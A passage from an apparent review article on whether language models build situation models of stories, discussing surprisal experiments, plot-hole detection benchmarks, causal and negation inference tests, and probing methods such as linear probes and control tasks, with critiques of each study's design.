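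The two middle rows of the table test comprehension better. Both texts mention one apple and one pear, so the presence of the word can't explain why "apple" was less surprising when Megan had eaten the apple. Recency can't explain it either, because the apple is mentioned closer to the critical sentence when she didn't eat it. The models evidently distinguished what she ate from what she didn't. However, in a similar experiment with the word "too", the models trained mainly on Dutch gave about the same surprisal in these two conditions.

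Success with "again" doesn't require a situation model, because a textbase that contains the proposition EAT (Megan, apple) is enough to make sense of a second apple. The experiment does show that surprisal can reflect more than word association, even in models much smaller than current ones.

Takmaz and colleagues also switched off 25 attention heads in a small Dutch GPT-2 model, the ones that behaved most differently between the two incoherent texts. This changed the surprisal of "apple" in the three conditions where the text had already mentioned an apple, but barely changed it in the fourth. They suggest the same heads link "again" to both real and false matches. But the heads might make any word that has already appeared more likely, which would produce the same pattern.

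A probe trained to identify the four conditions in this model reached about 72% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of its errors came from confusing coherent texts with the illusion.

### Finding plot holes

Each Mary story tests one prepared contradiction, but to find a plot hole in an ordinary story, a model has to work out which facts matter. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) defines a continuity error as a statement that must be false, given the rest of the story and what readers know about the world. This is stricter than the standard in the Mary stories, since a vegetarian could still order a cheeseburger.

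They created such errors by taking a fact from the first act of a published story and having a language model rewrite the story as if the fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. At least three people checked each result, and the researchers kept 207 flawed stories and added 207 unaltered ones. These were all under 1,200 words, and a second set of 200 stories ran from 1,200 to 4,000 words. The table shows how often each system correctly judged whether a story contained an error.

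| System | Shorter stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Comparing every pair of sentences | 53% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, writing out its steps | 64% | 56% |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 70% | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 73% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| English majors, on 50 stories | 76% | not tested |

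The second row shows the results of a text-only strategy. A smaller model trained to detect contradictions between sentences compared every pair of sentences in the story and did barely better than guessing. It often flagged sentences that conflict in isolation but not in context, much as "Mary is a vegetarian" conflicts with her order until the reader learns that Joan was mistaken. The better models must have used more of the context, although that could include stated propositions as well as a model of the situation.

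People mostly overlooked details, while models often reported errors that weren't there, for example when a character was lying or when an animal talked in a fairy tale. The models also miscounted living characters and misjudged how much time had passed, both failures to track the situation. More reasoning did not reliably help. Raising o1's reasoning effort from low to high left its accuracy at about 70%, although extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66% to 73%.

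All of these models are well behind current ones, and a newer test gives very different results. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements in stories of about 10,000 to 100,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported 119 in the right category, even when about 101,000 words separated the two statements. In an earlier trial, a weaker model found 93% in the shorter stories but only 53% in the longer ones. So the failures on long stories in 2025 were due more to the models of that time than to a fixed limit of language models.

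The newer test is easier in one respect, because each planted statement was explicit and conspicuous. A system with a good memory for the text could find the contradiction by comparing the two statements, without working out their consequences. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's detection was near-perfect, but it also reported the targeted kind of contradiction in 25% of 24 control cases, where the planted statements were compatible.

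### Contradictions in models' own stories

Models also contradict themselves when they write. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that errors in long generated stories were especially common in facts and timing, although its method cannot distinguish a mistake from a deliberate surprise. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), models developed stories over 20 steps, and 56% of the frontier models' contradictions appeared only after the tenth step. Short tests would therefore miss many of them.

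Wan and Chen tried to reduce such errors by giving the writing model something like a situation model in written form. After each chapter, the model updated a record of every character's location, goals, knowledge, possessions and condition, along with past events and unresolved plot threads. New descriptions of a character replaced the old ones. The model could also search earlier chapters and correct mistakes.

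Stories of about 100,000 words that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote with this system had 7.2 reported contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 11.8 when the model relied on a running summary. In stories of about 10,000 words, the rate was 6.4 with the system and 9.3 when the model wrote the whole story in one go and could attend to everything it had written. At this shorter length, the system helped OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna less, with a rate of 6.8 compared with 8.0, and a running summary worked equally well for that model.

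These counts are approximate, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the checking and often counted one contradiction several times. They still suggest that having the full text available doesn't keep a model's story consistent, and that an explicit record of the current situation can help.

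## Inferences that the text leaves unstated

Readers also fill in facts that a text never mentions. Psychologists group these inferences by what they do for the reader.

A bridging inference connects a new sentence to something earlier. If the story of Anna's key continued "The cold metal pressed against her leg", a reader would have to infer that the metal is the key in her pocket. An elaborative inference adds a fact that isn't needed to make sense of the text. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) gives the example of a fish that eats a worm. We can guess that the fish was hungrier beforehand and that the worm is now dead. A predictive inference is about what will happen next, as when a reader expects Anna to unlock something in the garden.

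Only some of these inferences need a situation model. The link from "she" to Anna is a bridging inference, but it belongs to the textbase. The link from the metal to the key depends on where the key is now, so it needs a situation model. So does the elaborative inference that Anna's box is empty, which combines several facts about this particular box. The inference that the worm died is a less clear case, because a strong association between being eaten and dying would give the same answer. Predictions are often the weakest evidence, since anyone who knows what keys are for might expect Anna to unlock something. A prediction is stronger evidence if it depends on the details of the story, for example that this key fits the shed but not the gate.

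### A cake without decorations

Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, tested inferences about causes. They wrote 21 stories about everyday activities, each with a late event that depends on an earlier one. In one story, Anne bakes a cake for a party and eventually adds star-shaped sprinkles. In one version, she gets out her cake decorations early on, so the cause is stated. In another, she realises she doesn't have any, which rules the cause out. The third version never mentions decorations, so the cause is left unstated. About 70 words of other baking steps separate the two events.

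The researchers had 251 native English speakers read three stories each, one in each version, and timed them on the sentence with the late event. People took about 23% longer per character when the story had ruled out the cause than when it had stated it. When the story left the cause out, they read the sentence about as fast as when it was stated, so they apparently had no trouble with an event that the story had not prepared them for.

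Readers may just have found nothing odd about the sprinkles, without having inferred that Anne got out the decorations. After each story, they rated from 0 to 7 how sure they were that the earlier event had happened. The average was 6.41 when the story stated it, 4.85 when the story left it out and 3.67 when the story ruled it out. Readers were also less sure about the late event when its cause was missing (4.91, compared with 6.13), even though the story stated that event. Hong and colleagues suggest that an event with no stated cause gets less attention and is harder to recall. Readers treated a missing cause like a stated one while reading, but not when asked afterwards.

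The researchers gave the same stories to 35 models. Twenty predict text from left to right, and the other 15 are masked models, which fill in a gap using the words on both sides. Eight of the left-to-right models gave the late event a reliably higher surprisal when the story had ruled out its cause, and did the same on a larger set of stories by other researchers. All eight were versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Vicuna, an open chatbot model from 2023. No masked model showed the effect reliably on both sets. Hong and colleagues caution that they ran many tests without correcting for how many they ran, and that most individual results would not be statistically significant after a correction.

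None of the eight models responded to a missing cause as the readers did. All of them gave the late event a higher surprisal when the cause was missing than when the story stated it. None gave the event a reliably lower surprisal when the cause was missing than when the story ruled it out, and one smaller version of GPT-3 gave it a reliably higher surprisal when the cause was missing. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models make poor use of script knowledge, which is knowledge of how routine activities such as baking usually go.

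### What GPT-3 expected Anne to do

An earlier version of the paper, which Hong and colleagues posted in 2023, includes GPT-3's figures for "added star-shaped sprinkles". The scores in the last column are useful only for comparing the three versions.

| Earlier in the story | Probability of "added" | Probability of "star" | Surprisal score for the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne gets out the cake decorations | 0.09 | 0.00 | 20.31 |
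| No mention of decorations | 0.02 | 0.00 | 27.94 |
| Anne has no cake decorations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 27.98 |

Nearly all the surprisal comes from the first two words. After "star", GPT-3 gave each remaining piece of the phrase a probability of at least 0.95. The score therefore depends heavily on "star", which is hard to predict even for someone who knows that Anne has decorations.

GPT-3 behaved slightly like the human readers on the word "added", giving it a higher probability when the cause was missing than when the story ruled it out. But its scores for the whole phrase were almost identical, so the words after "added" must have been slightly easier to predict when Anne had no decorations. That version mentions cake decorations, if only to say that she has none, and this may have made "sprinkles" more likely. This is only one story, with probabilities rounded to two decimal places, but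 it illustrates a problem with the whole comparison.

A story that leaves out a cause also leaves out words related to it. Surprisal might rise because the model fails to infer the decorations, or because nothing in the text is associated with sprinkles. Hong and colleagues suggest that related words may have lowered surprisal in the stories that ruled out the cause. As this explanation predicts, seven of the eight models had a higher average surprisal when the cause was missing than when it was ruled out. The difference was reliable in only one model.

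A follow-up experiment tested whether the models instead had trouble with negation. The researchers asked two models whether cake decorations were available to Anne, right after the early event and just before the late one. A GPT-3.5 model was right more than 90% of the time, while an older GPT-3 model did badly when the story ruled the decorations out. Hong and colleagues take this as support for their view that the newer models lack usable script knowledge. But the questions covered only the stories that stated or ruled out the cause, so they don't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or the story lacked the relevant words. A better control would mention cake decorations without giving Anne any, for instance in a magazine on the kitchen table. If surprisal then fell to almost the level of the first version, word association would explain most of the difference.

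Surprisal depends on how strongly a model expected particular words, while reading time also reflects how easily a person can make sense of an event after reading about it. Anne could do many things with a frosted cake, and a reader can accept sprinkles without having expected them. Asking people to guess the next words in each version would be a fairer comparison. If they also guessed sprinkles less often when the story hadn't mentioned decorations, the models' surprisal would look quite human. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what the models predicted, but weak evidence that they couldn't make the inference.

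### Soup on the table

In *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2025) asked whether language models' correct answers about everyday situations reflect understanding or only association. They found that the models sometimes answered correctly for the wrong reason, and sometimes made serious mistakes by applying the wrong model of the situation, often in human-like ways. The conference published only an abstract, without materials or numbers, but Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) studied the same question in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. They gave 433 short problems to 46 models, and 142 people answered 55 problems each.

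In one problem, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In a second, which differs by one word, the soup is on the table, so it should get colder. Relying on the association between soup, stoves and warmth gives the wrong answer to the second problem. People and models did well on the first and badly on the second. But people usually chose correctly when told that the soup got colder and asked where it had been, so they evidently had the relevant knowledge but didn't always use it.

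People averaged 71% across the problems, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Google's Gemma 4 12B, the model whose errors most resembled people's, scored 61%. People tended to expect an effect even when there was none. They were right 92% of the time when an action changed an object's state, but 79% when it didn't, as when an empty glass stands on a table while Ali fills the sink. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the errors, because people in a second group often repeated them when they saw the same problem again.

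Details that shouldn't matter had large effects on accuracy. In one scenario, Ali turned on the stove while the coffee was on the table, so the coffee would get colder, and 79% of answers were correct. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% were correct.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching. They support this with an experiment on attention heads in Gemma 4 12B. Some heads responded more to changes that should affect the answer, such as from "North" to "South", while others responded more to changes that shouldn't, such as from a painting to a mountain. Switching off the second group made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the first had less effect. The same pattern held on average across 15 models. But the researchers could not inspect the internal mechanisms of GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-R1, which made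 the fewest mistakes, so the result may not apply to them.

The stew result could also reflect a reasonable bridging inference. A reader who wonders why the text mentions the stove may infer that Ali is going to heat the stew on it, which requires a richer idea of the situation than the official answer does. People rarely heat coffee on a stove, so they have less reason to make the same inference about coffee. If the problem stated that Ali leaves the stew on the table, a wrong answer would be better evidence of pattern matching.

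### Things that a sentence denies

A reader must also infer what a situation does not contain. A situation model built from "Arthur doesn't own a dog" has no dog in it, even though the sentence includes the word "dog". *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* (Schuster and Linzen, 2022) tested whether GPT-3 and four sizes of GPT-2 make this inference.

The models were usually less likely to continue with a reference to the dog when Arthur didn't own one. They might have learned only that negative sentences tend to lead to certain continuations, so the researchers put both cases in one sentence, such as "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat". The next sentence refers either to the dog, which makes sense, or to the cat, which doesn't. GPT-3 chose correctly more often than chance. But when the researchers also swapped the animals and the order of the clauses, it was right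 on all four versions only about half the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. When GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2 wrote their own continuations, more than a fifth referred to something that didn't exist in the situation.

Newer models are much better at distinguishing texts that introduce something from texts that don't. Zhu and Frank (2024), in *LIEDER*, found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models almost always gave "The dog is very cute" a higher probability after a text with one dog than after a text with none. They did worse when the text said that John owned a dog and Mark owned one too, which leaves it unclear which dog "the dog" refers to. The models seemed not to recognize that the two mentions introduce different dogs unless the text made this explicit.

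*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mix of success and failure in small Llama 3 models and two older OpenAI models. All distinguished a farmer who owned a cow from one who didn't. Several had trouble with "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow", which means there is a cow. Adding "in fact" to the next sentence could reverse their preferences.

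Failing these tests is stronger evidence against a situation model than passing them is for one. A system can reject a later mention of John's cat using only a textbase that records the statement that he has no cat. But a system that represented the situation should still reject the mention when the order of the clauses is switched.

### Impossible and unlikely events

Inferences also depend on general knowledge of which events are likely. *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) tested this knowledge with pairs of standalone sentences that contain the same words in different roles, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". A model passed if it gave the plausible sentence a higher probability. Other pairs contrasted a likely event with an unlikely one, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny.

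| | Possible or impossible | Likely or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT 30B | 97% | 84% |
| GPT-J 6B | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 XL | 95% | 74% |
| RoBERTa large | 98% | 78% |
| BERT large | 95% | 77% |

Because both sentences in a pair use the same words, a model can't tell them apart by the simplest kind of word association. But it can reject the laptop sentence by learning that buyers are people, whereas rejecting the nanny sentence requires knowledge of who usually teaches whom. The choice of words also strongly influenced the probabilities. If a model gave one sentence in a pair a high probability, it tended to give the other a high probability too, even though only one was plausible.

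Larger models did better on the unlikely events, and Lepori and colleagues later found that improbable events can be distinguished from impossible ones using a model's hidden states. Large models still made mistakes on simple cases in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), a broader test of physical, social and relational concepts. These results concern general knowledge, so they don't show whether a language model builds a situation model. In a particular story, the boy might be tutoring his nanny for a language exam, and a language model that relied only on general knowledge would get it wrong.

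### When similar stories are in the training data

Every inference test depends on knowledge of the world, which a language model acquires in training. People also learn from experience that decorating a cake takes decorations, so this dependence is not a flaw in itself. A problem arises when the training data contain the test item, or one so similar that a model can answer without using the facts of the story. Psychologists have been writing about Mary's cheeseburger since 1993, usually explaining the contradiction, and recent models' training data probably include some of those papers.

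Kauf and colleagues note that large models can memorise a lot of text word for word. They also cite studies in which models' high scores on tests of world knowledge fell to chance once researchers controlled for which words often occur together. Schuster and Linzen caution that high accuracy on their test is necessary for tracking entities as humans do, but may not be sufficient. They recommend using the test only on models that have not been trained on similar examples, which is hard to ensure once a test is public.

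Hong and colleagues first posted their paper in November 2023, after OpenAI had released the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models they tested, so those models probably hadn't memorised the stories. A model trained today might have memorised them, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it inferred the cause from the story. A wrong answer would still be informative, because having the same item in the training data should normally make it easier.

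Memorisation helps less when changing a detail of the question reverses the answer. A model that has only learned that stoves make soup warmer will also say that soup on the table gets warmer. Memorised answers alone therefore do not easily explain GPT-5.2's score of 87% on a set with many such changes, although the model might have learned the general format.

A stricter test would use a rule that holds only in the story. Suppose Anna's box turns any metal left in it overnight into glass. She leaves the key inside until morning, takes it out and drops it on a stone floor. A model that predicts the key will shatter must have combined the story's rule with the fact that glass breaks easily, because brass keys don't normally break. If she had taken the key out the evening before, the model should predict that it won't break.

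## What probes can read from a model's internal activity

A correct answer about Anna's box could come from a situation model, from a search of the text after reading the question, or from a similar story in the training data. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a fact can be read from the hidden states a model produces while it processes the text, so the model doesn't need to be asked a question. The probes that distinguished contradictory stories about Mary from coherent ones worked this way.

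### Training a linear probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model represents Anna's box as empty at the end of the story. We write a few thousand short stories in which a box ends up empty half the time. We run the model on each story and save the hidden state *h* at one token and layer, for example the final full stop in layer 20. Each hidden state gets a label, 1 if the box is empty and 0 if it isn't. We then fit a classifier to some of the stories:

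p(empty | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a single number. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels more probable, and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe's accuracy is the share of new stories for which it gives the correct label a probability above 0.5.

A hidden state *h* of only three numbers might be (2, −1, 0.5), and training might have produced *w* = (1, 0.5, −2) and *b* = 0.1. Then w·h + b is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65, so the probe would classify the box as empty.

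High probe accuracy shows that the hidden states contain enough information to work out the fact, but the model may never use that information. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that a model may be unable to use the representations it forms from its context when making later predictions.

A probe may also compute something that the model did not. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 if the box held only a key, another is 1 if Anna took the key out, and both are 0 otherwise. The text states both facts. A linear probe can add the two numbers and subtract 1.5, which gives a positive result only if both facts are true. The probe would then identify empty boxes perfectly, even though the model had stored only a textbase and had not computed that the box was empty.

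### Control tasks and baselines

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by itself. Their examples come from grammar. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that it could learn to label "walk" as a verb just by recognising the word, without any information about its role in the sentence. To build a control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label and relabel the text accordingly. They then train the same kind of probe on the random labels and compare the two results:

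selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scored 92% on the real task and 88% on the control task, its selectivity would be only 4 points, and much of its success could come from memorising words. A probe that scored 90% and 55% would be more informative. Hewitt and Liang found that, for predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy.

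Two papers criticise the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) observes that the best possible system for a control task relies purely on memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. In its experiments, replacing a trained model with a random one substantially lowered accuracy on the control task, so the score depended on the hidden states as well as on the probe.

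Random labels for words are a poor control for stories, because a probe for situations has to give different answers about the same word. For example, "box" can refer to an empty box in one story and a full one in the next. More useful comparisons are a guess made without using the model, a probe on a network with random weights, and a probe on the hidden states of the wrong object.

### Beakers and a treasure chest

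Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used all three comparisons in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They tested two small models, BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million), on two kinds of text.

The Alchemy texts describe seven beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. If the first beaker holds one unit of green and somebody pours in three units of red and mixes, the beaker then holds four units of brown. The TextWorld texts are transcripts of a simple adventure game in which a player explores rooms and handles objects. The paper's opening example is nearly the same as Anna's story. A chest contains only an old key, and the player picks it up. The chest is now empty, although that isn't in the text.

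They first trained the models further on each kind of text, to predict the next instruction or the next move in the game, and never gave them the true state. Then they froze the models and trained the probes. The Alchemy probe compares two vectors. One is the average *h* of the hidden states for the words that give a beaker's initial contents. The other is the average *e* of the model's hidden states for a possible final state, such as "the first beaker has 4 brown". The probe chooses the final state with the highest score:

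score = e·(Wh + b)

Training adjusts only *W* and *b*. The TextWorld probe is similar, but it classifies each statement as true, false or unknown, since a player may not have tried a key in a door yet. The table shows the percentage of beakers, objects or pairs of objects for which the probe got every fact right.

| | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
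| Probe on T5 without the further training | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Probe on a network trained only on these texts | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

Most of the advantage over the random network came from ordinary pretraining. T5 did nearly as well without any training on beakers, while a network trained only on beakers did no better than guessing that nothing had changed.

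Getting a complete situation right was much harder. The linear probe recovered all seven beakers in 14.3% of the Alchemy texts on T5 and 7.6% on BART. The T5 result is about what we would expect if the probe got each beaker right three-quarters of the time and its errors were independent. A full BART decoder, the part of the model that generates text, recovered 53.5% of complete situations when used in place of the linear probe.

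Li and colleagues suggest that the model may store some of the state in a form that a linear probe can't read. But a decoder is powerful enough to work out the effects of instructions itself. The decoder recovered nothing from a network with random weights, but this doesn't rule out that possibility, because that network's hidden states may be a poor record of the text as well as of the beakers.

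### Most of the correct answers were easy

Guessing that nothing has changed works well on Alchemy because each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, and the researchers probed all seven after every instruction. Kim and Schuster reanalysed the results with this in mind and found that the beaker's final state was the same as its initial one in 62.7% of cases, so the answer was already in the opening description. In another 24.9%, the beaker started with some liquid and ended up empty. An instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" is often enough to show that the beaker is empty, whatever it held before.

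These two groups make up 87.6% of the cases. The probe was right about 86.8% of them, but only 3.1% of the rest. For 1,000 beakers, that works out as follows:

| | Beakers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged or empty | 876 | 760 |
| Changed and not empty | 124 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 764 |

The probe was 76% accurate overall, but it almost never identified a beaker's contents when that required combining the opening description with a later change. A simple rule that reported the initial contents unless the beaker had been emptied would be right in up to 876 cases, more than the probe was.

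In the error analysis by Li and colleagues, the probe on BART was correct for 55.4% of the beakers that an instruction had changed. This looks better than the other analysis, but about two-thirds of the changed beakers ended up empty. The two analyses are consistent if nearly all the correct answers were about those empty beakers. The probe also strongly tended to choose "empty", which accounted for 63.2% of its mistakes.

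Anna's box would be a harder case than a drained beaker, because no single sentence in her story shows that it is empty.

The TextWorld result has a similar problem because some facts are the same in every game, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom. Kim and Schuster found that guessing the most common answer in the training data was right 88.5% of the time. The probe on T5 made far fewer errors, 3.1% compared with 11.5%, so T5's hidden states probably provided additional information. A better test would report accuracy only for facts that changed during the game and that no single line reveals.

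Kim and Schuster do not conclude that T5 and BART can't track entities, because the fault may lie in the texts. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated language models on Alchemy by their predictions and also reports less encouraging results, contrary to those of Li and colleagues. Adding the true state of the beakers to the training text significantly improved both the models' knowledge of the state and their predictions of the next instruction. If the models had already kept an accurate record of the beakers, the extra information should have helped less.

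*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* notes that later studies of the internal activity of ordinary pretrained models mostly used texts in which nothing moves. It examines the boxes task with the state changes included.

### Where the models stored the state

Li and colleagues also compared probes at different words. In Alchemy, probes predicted a beaker's final state best from the description of that beaker's initial contents, especially the word for its colour. Probes on the description of a different beaker did barely better than guessing the most common final state. This is evidence that the model linked the information to the right beaker.

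In BART and T5, the hidden states for words at the start of a text can carry the result of a later instruction because attention runs in both directions in the part of the model that reads the text. The hidden states for "2 red", for example, can draw on a later instruction to drain that beaker. In most current chatbots attention runs only backwards, so a probe at "held a brass key" could never find that Anna's box ends up empty. We can therefore infer little from the location in this experiment about where to look in newer models.

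The TextWorld results were less clear. A probe on the last mention of an object did better than one on the first mention (97.6% compared with 95.9% for T5). But a probe that read facts about a chest from the hidden states for another object, such as a key, lost only one to three percentage points. The models may spread information about a room over many words. Facts that are nearly always true would also keep the drop small, because a probe can predict them from any word.

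### Editing a beaker

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models used this information. They wrote two texts that began with the same description of the beakers. In the first text, beaker A was then drained completely, and in the second, beaker B was. They ran the model on both texts, then replaced the first text's hidden states for the description of beaker B with the matching ones from the second text. If those hidden states represent the beaker's current contents, the model should now treat both beakers as empty, although only one is drained in each text.

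The model then generated the next instruction. The researchers counted how often that instruction was possible with both beakers empty, since no one can pour from, drain or mix an empty beaker.

| Hidden states | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| First text, unedited | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Second text, unedited | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Edited | 57.7% | 75.4% |

Replacing the hidden states for the opening description clearly affected what the models wrote. Kim and Schuster object that the new hidden states always came from a text in which the beaker was drained completely. The word "drain" might alter the description's hidden states in a way that makes the model avoid that beaker, without any representation of how much liquid is in it. To rule this out, they suggest repeating the experiment with more complex operations that don't give away the final state. For example, an edit could change a beaker from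 four units to one, and the researchers could check whether the model stopped writing about draining two units from it but still sometimes wrote about draining one.

### Keeping only what a task needs

A probe can also fail to find a fact because the model doesn't need it at that point. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) tested this with a planning task. A text describes a row of containers, their contents and an agent standing at one of them. It then gives the arrangement the agent should produce, and the model must write a series of moves, such as going left or grabbing a book.

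The researchers trained probes with one hidden layer on the model's hidden states while it wrote the plan. They looked for two kinds of information. Some facts belong to a full description of the situation, such as what each container holds. Others matter for the next steps, such as the direction of the next object to pick up. To compare facts that differ in how easy they are to guess, they converted each probe's score *x* with the score *β* of a random guess:

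recovery rate = 100 × max(x − β, 0) / (1 − β)

As the table shows, Llama 2 13B reached the goal 3% of the time before training on the task and 88% of the time afterwards.

| Fact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent is | 17 | 98 |
| Objects within the agent's reach | 44 | 91 |
| Direction of the next object | 18 | 92 |
| Next object to handle | 12 | 80 |
| Current contents of each container | 4 | 8 |
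| Names of the containers in order | 21 | 18 |

Training made probes much better at recovering facts that helped with the next move but barely changed how well they recovered the full contents. Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that the models mostly kept a representation suited to the goal. A variation on the task supports this conclusion. In the original task the objects' colours didn't matter, and the probes couldn't recover them. In the new version the agent had to paint some objects, and the model then partly represented whether a nearby object was *not* a particular colour, which determines whether the agent is allowed to paint it. The recovery rate for this fact was 38 instead of 0, but the colour itself remained almost unrecoverable.

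The hidden states still held some information about the full contents. A probe given the hidden states at the mentions of an object could recover the object's container almost perfectly. Those mentions may be close to the statement of where the object is, so the hidden states might only record the text. Even so, the result shows that what a probe can recover depends heavily on which token it examines.

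People, too, probably represent only some properties of a situation, as Zwaan and Radvansky suggest. So if a probe at the final full stop doesn't detect that the box is empty, that is weak evidence against a situation model, unless the story makes the box's contents relevant at that point.

### Facts learned in training

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, asked whether models connect people with their roles in an event or just memorise sentences. They used 500 invented facts, such as a film director named Paxton presenting a new movie concept to a producer named Helen and an actor named Blake. They wrote ten versions of each fact and used them to train ten open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

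Given a training sentence up to the verb, the models completed it exactly 76% to 87% of the time. But when asked to name the person in a given role, such as the director who had presented the concept, they gave the exact answer only 10% to 24% of the time. Training them on some of the role questions too raised the range to 16% to 31%, so the unfamiliar format explains only part of the gap.

Other features of the test may have widened the gap. In the example about Paxton, the name comes before the verb, so it was in the prompt rather than in the text the model learned to produce. The ten versions vary the word order, which should reduce this problem, though perhaps not for every fact. Some questions are also hard to understand, including one about "the subject that Captain James Morrison was rescued". Finally, the models had to recall facts from training because the original sentence was not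 in the context window. This tests long-term memory, whereas someone asking about Anna's key usually leaves the story in context.

The probes are closer to the usual test of a situation model, because the sentence was in the model's input when Ma and colleagues recorded the hidden states. They trained each probe to decide whether a role, such as "director", and a name belonged together, based on the hidden states for each. No model reached 0.5 on any of the three measures, and the probes missed many of the correct pairs. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models had not encoded which name went with which role.

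The linear probe could not have detected such a match reliably, however good the hidden states were. Its score is a sum of separate contributions from the role and the name:

score(role, name) = u·h(role) + v·h(name) + b

The scores for director–Paxton and producer–Helen must therefore add up to the same total as those for director–Helen and producer–Paxton. The probe can't score the first two pairs above zero and the last two below it, because the totals would then differ. It can learn that a certain word is often part of a correct pair, but it can't represent that two particular words go together.

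The researchers also tried more flexible probes, including one that multiplied the two hidden states together, number by number. These could represent a match in principle, but they also did poorly. Some scored near zero, although 47% of the pairs were correct matches and a probe that always answered "match" would have found all of them. This suggests that the probes had learned to answer "no match" for almost any input, and the researchers suspect overfitting. They also found that attention between a role and its own name was higher on average than attention between the role and unrelated words, although some unrelated words received more. The behavioural results are therefore reasonable evidence that these models were much better at reciting facts than at using them, but the probe results provide little evidence about what the hidden states contained.

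### Who saved whom

Researchers can also study hidden states by measuring how similar they are for different sentences. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote four variations of each of 94 simple sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author". They compared the hidden states at the end of each sentence in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, and at a special token that stands for the whole sentence in BERT. They used cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. They also asked 120 people to rate how similar the sentences were, from 1 to 100.

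| Compared with "The lawyer saved the author" | Same roles? | Same form? | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | no | yes | most similar | low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | yes | no | second | high |
| The attorney rescued the writer | yes | yes | third | high |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | no | no | least similar | low |

People grouped the sentences by who saved whom. Their ratings did not differ reliably between the two sentences that kept the original roles, or between the two that reversed them. All four models put the reversed sentence closest to the original, ahead of the passive sentence that describes the same event. Shared words also mattered a good deal, since the models ranked the two sentences that kept "lawyer", "author" and "saved" first and second.

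This shows what has the most influence on the hidden states as a whole. Information about roles could still occupy a small part of them, so the researchers also trained linear classifiers. They wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, using 12 grammatical forms, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". A classifier received the difference between the hidden states of two sentences and had to decide whether the giver and receiver were the same in both. The researchers trained it on ten forms and tested it on the other two, which made it harder to succeed by using patterns specific to certain wordings.

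Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its scores ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which forms the researchers held out. As a rough comparison, about 70% of people gave a higher rating to the pair with the same roles.

A linear classifier may have been poorly suited to this question. Suppose one direction in the hidden state has the value 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. The difference between two sentences is 0 if they have the same giver. If they have different givers, it is 2 or −2, depending on which sentence comes first. No single cut-off separates 0 from both values. The classifier could succeed if the sentences were ordered so that every pair with different givers produced the same sign, and the high scores on some forms show that it sometimes did succeed. A probe that identified the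 giver in one sentence at a time would be easier to interpret.

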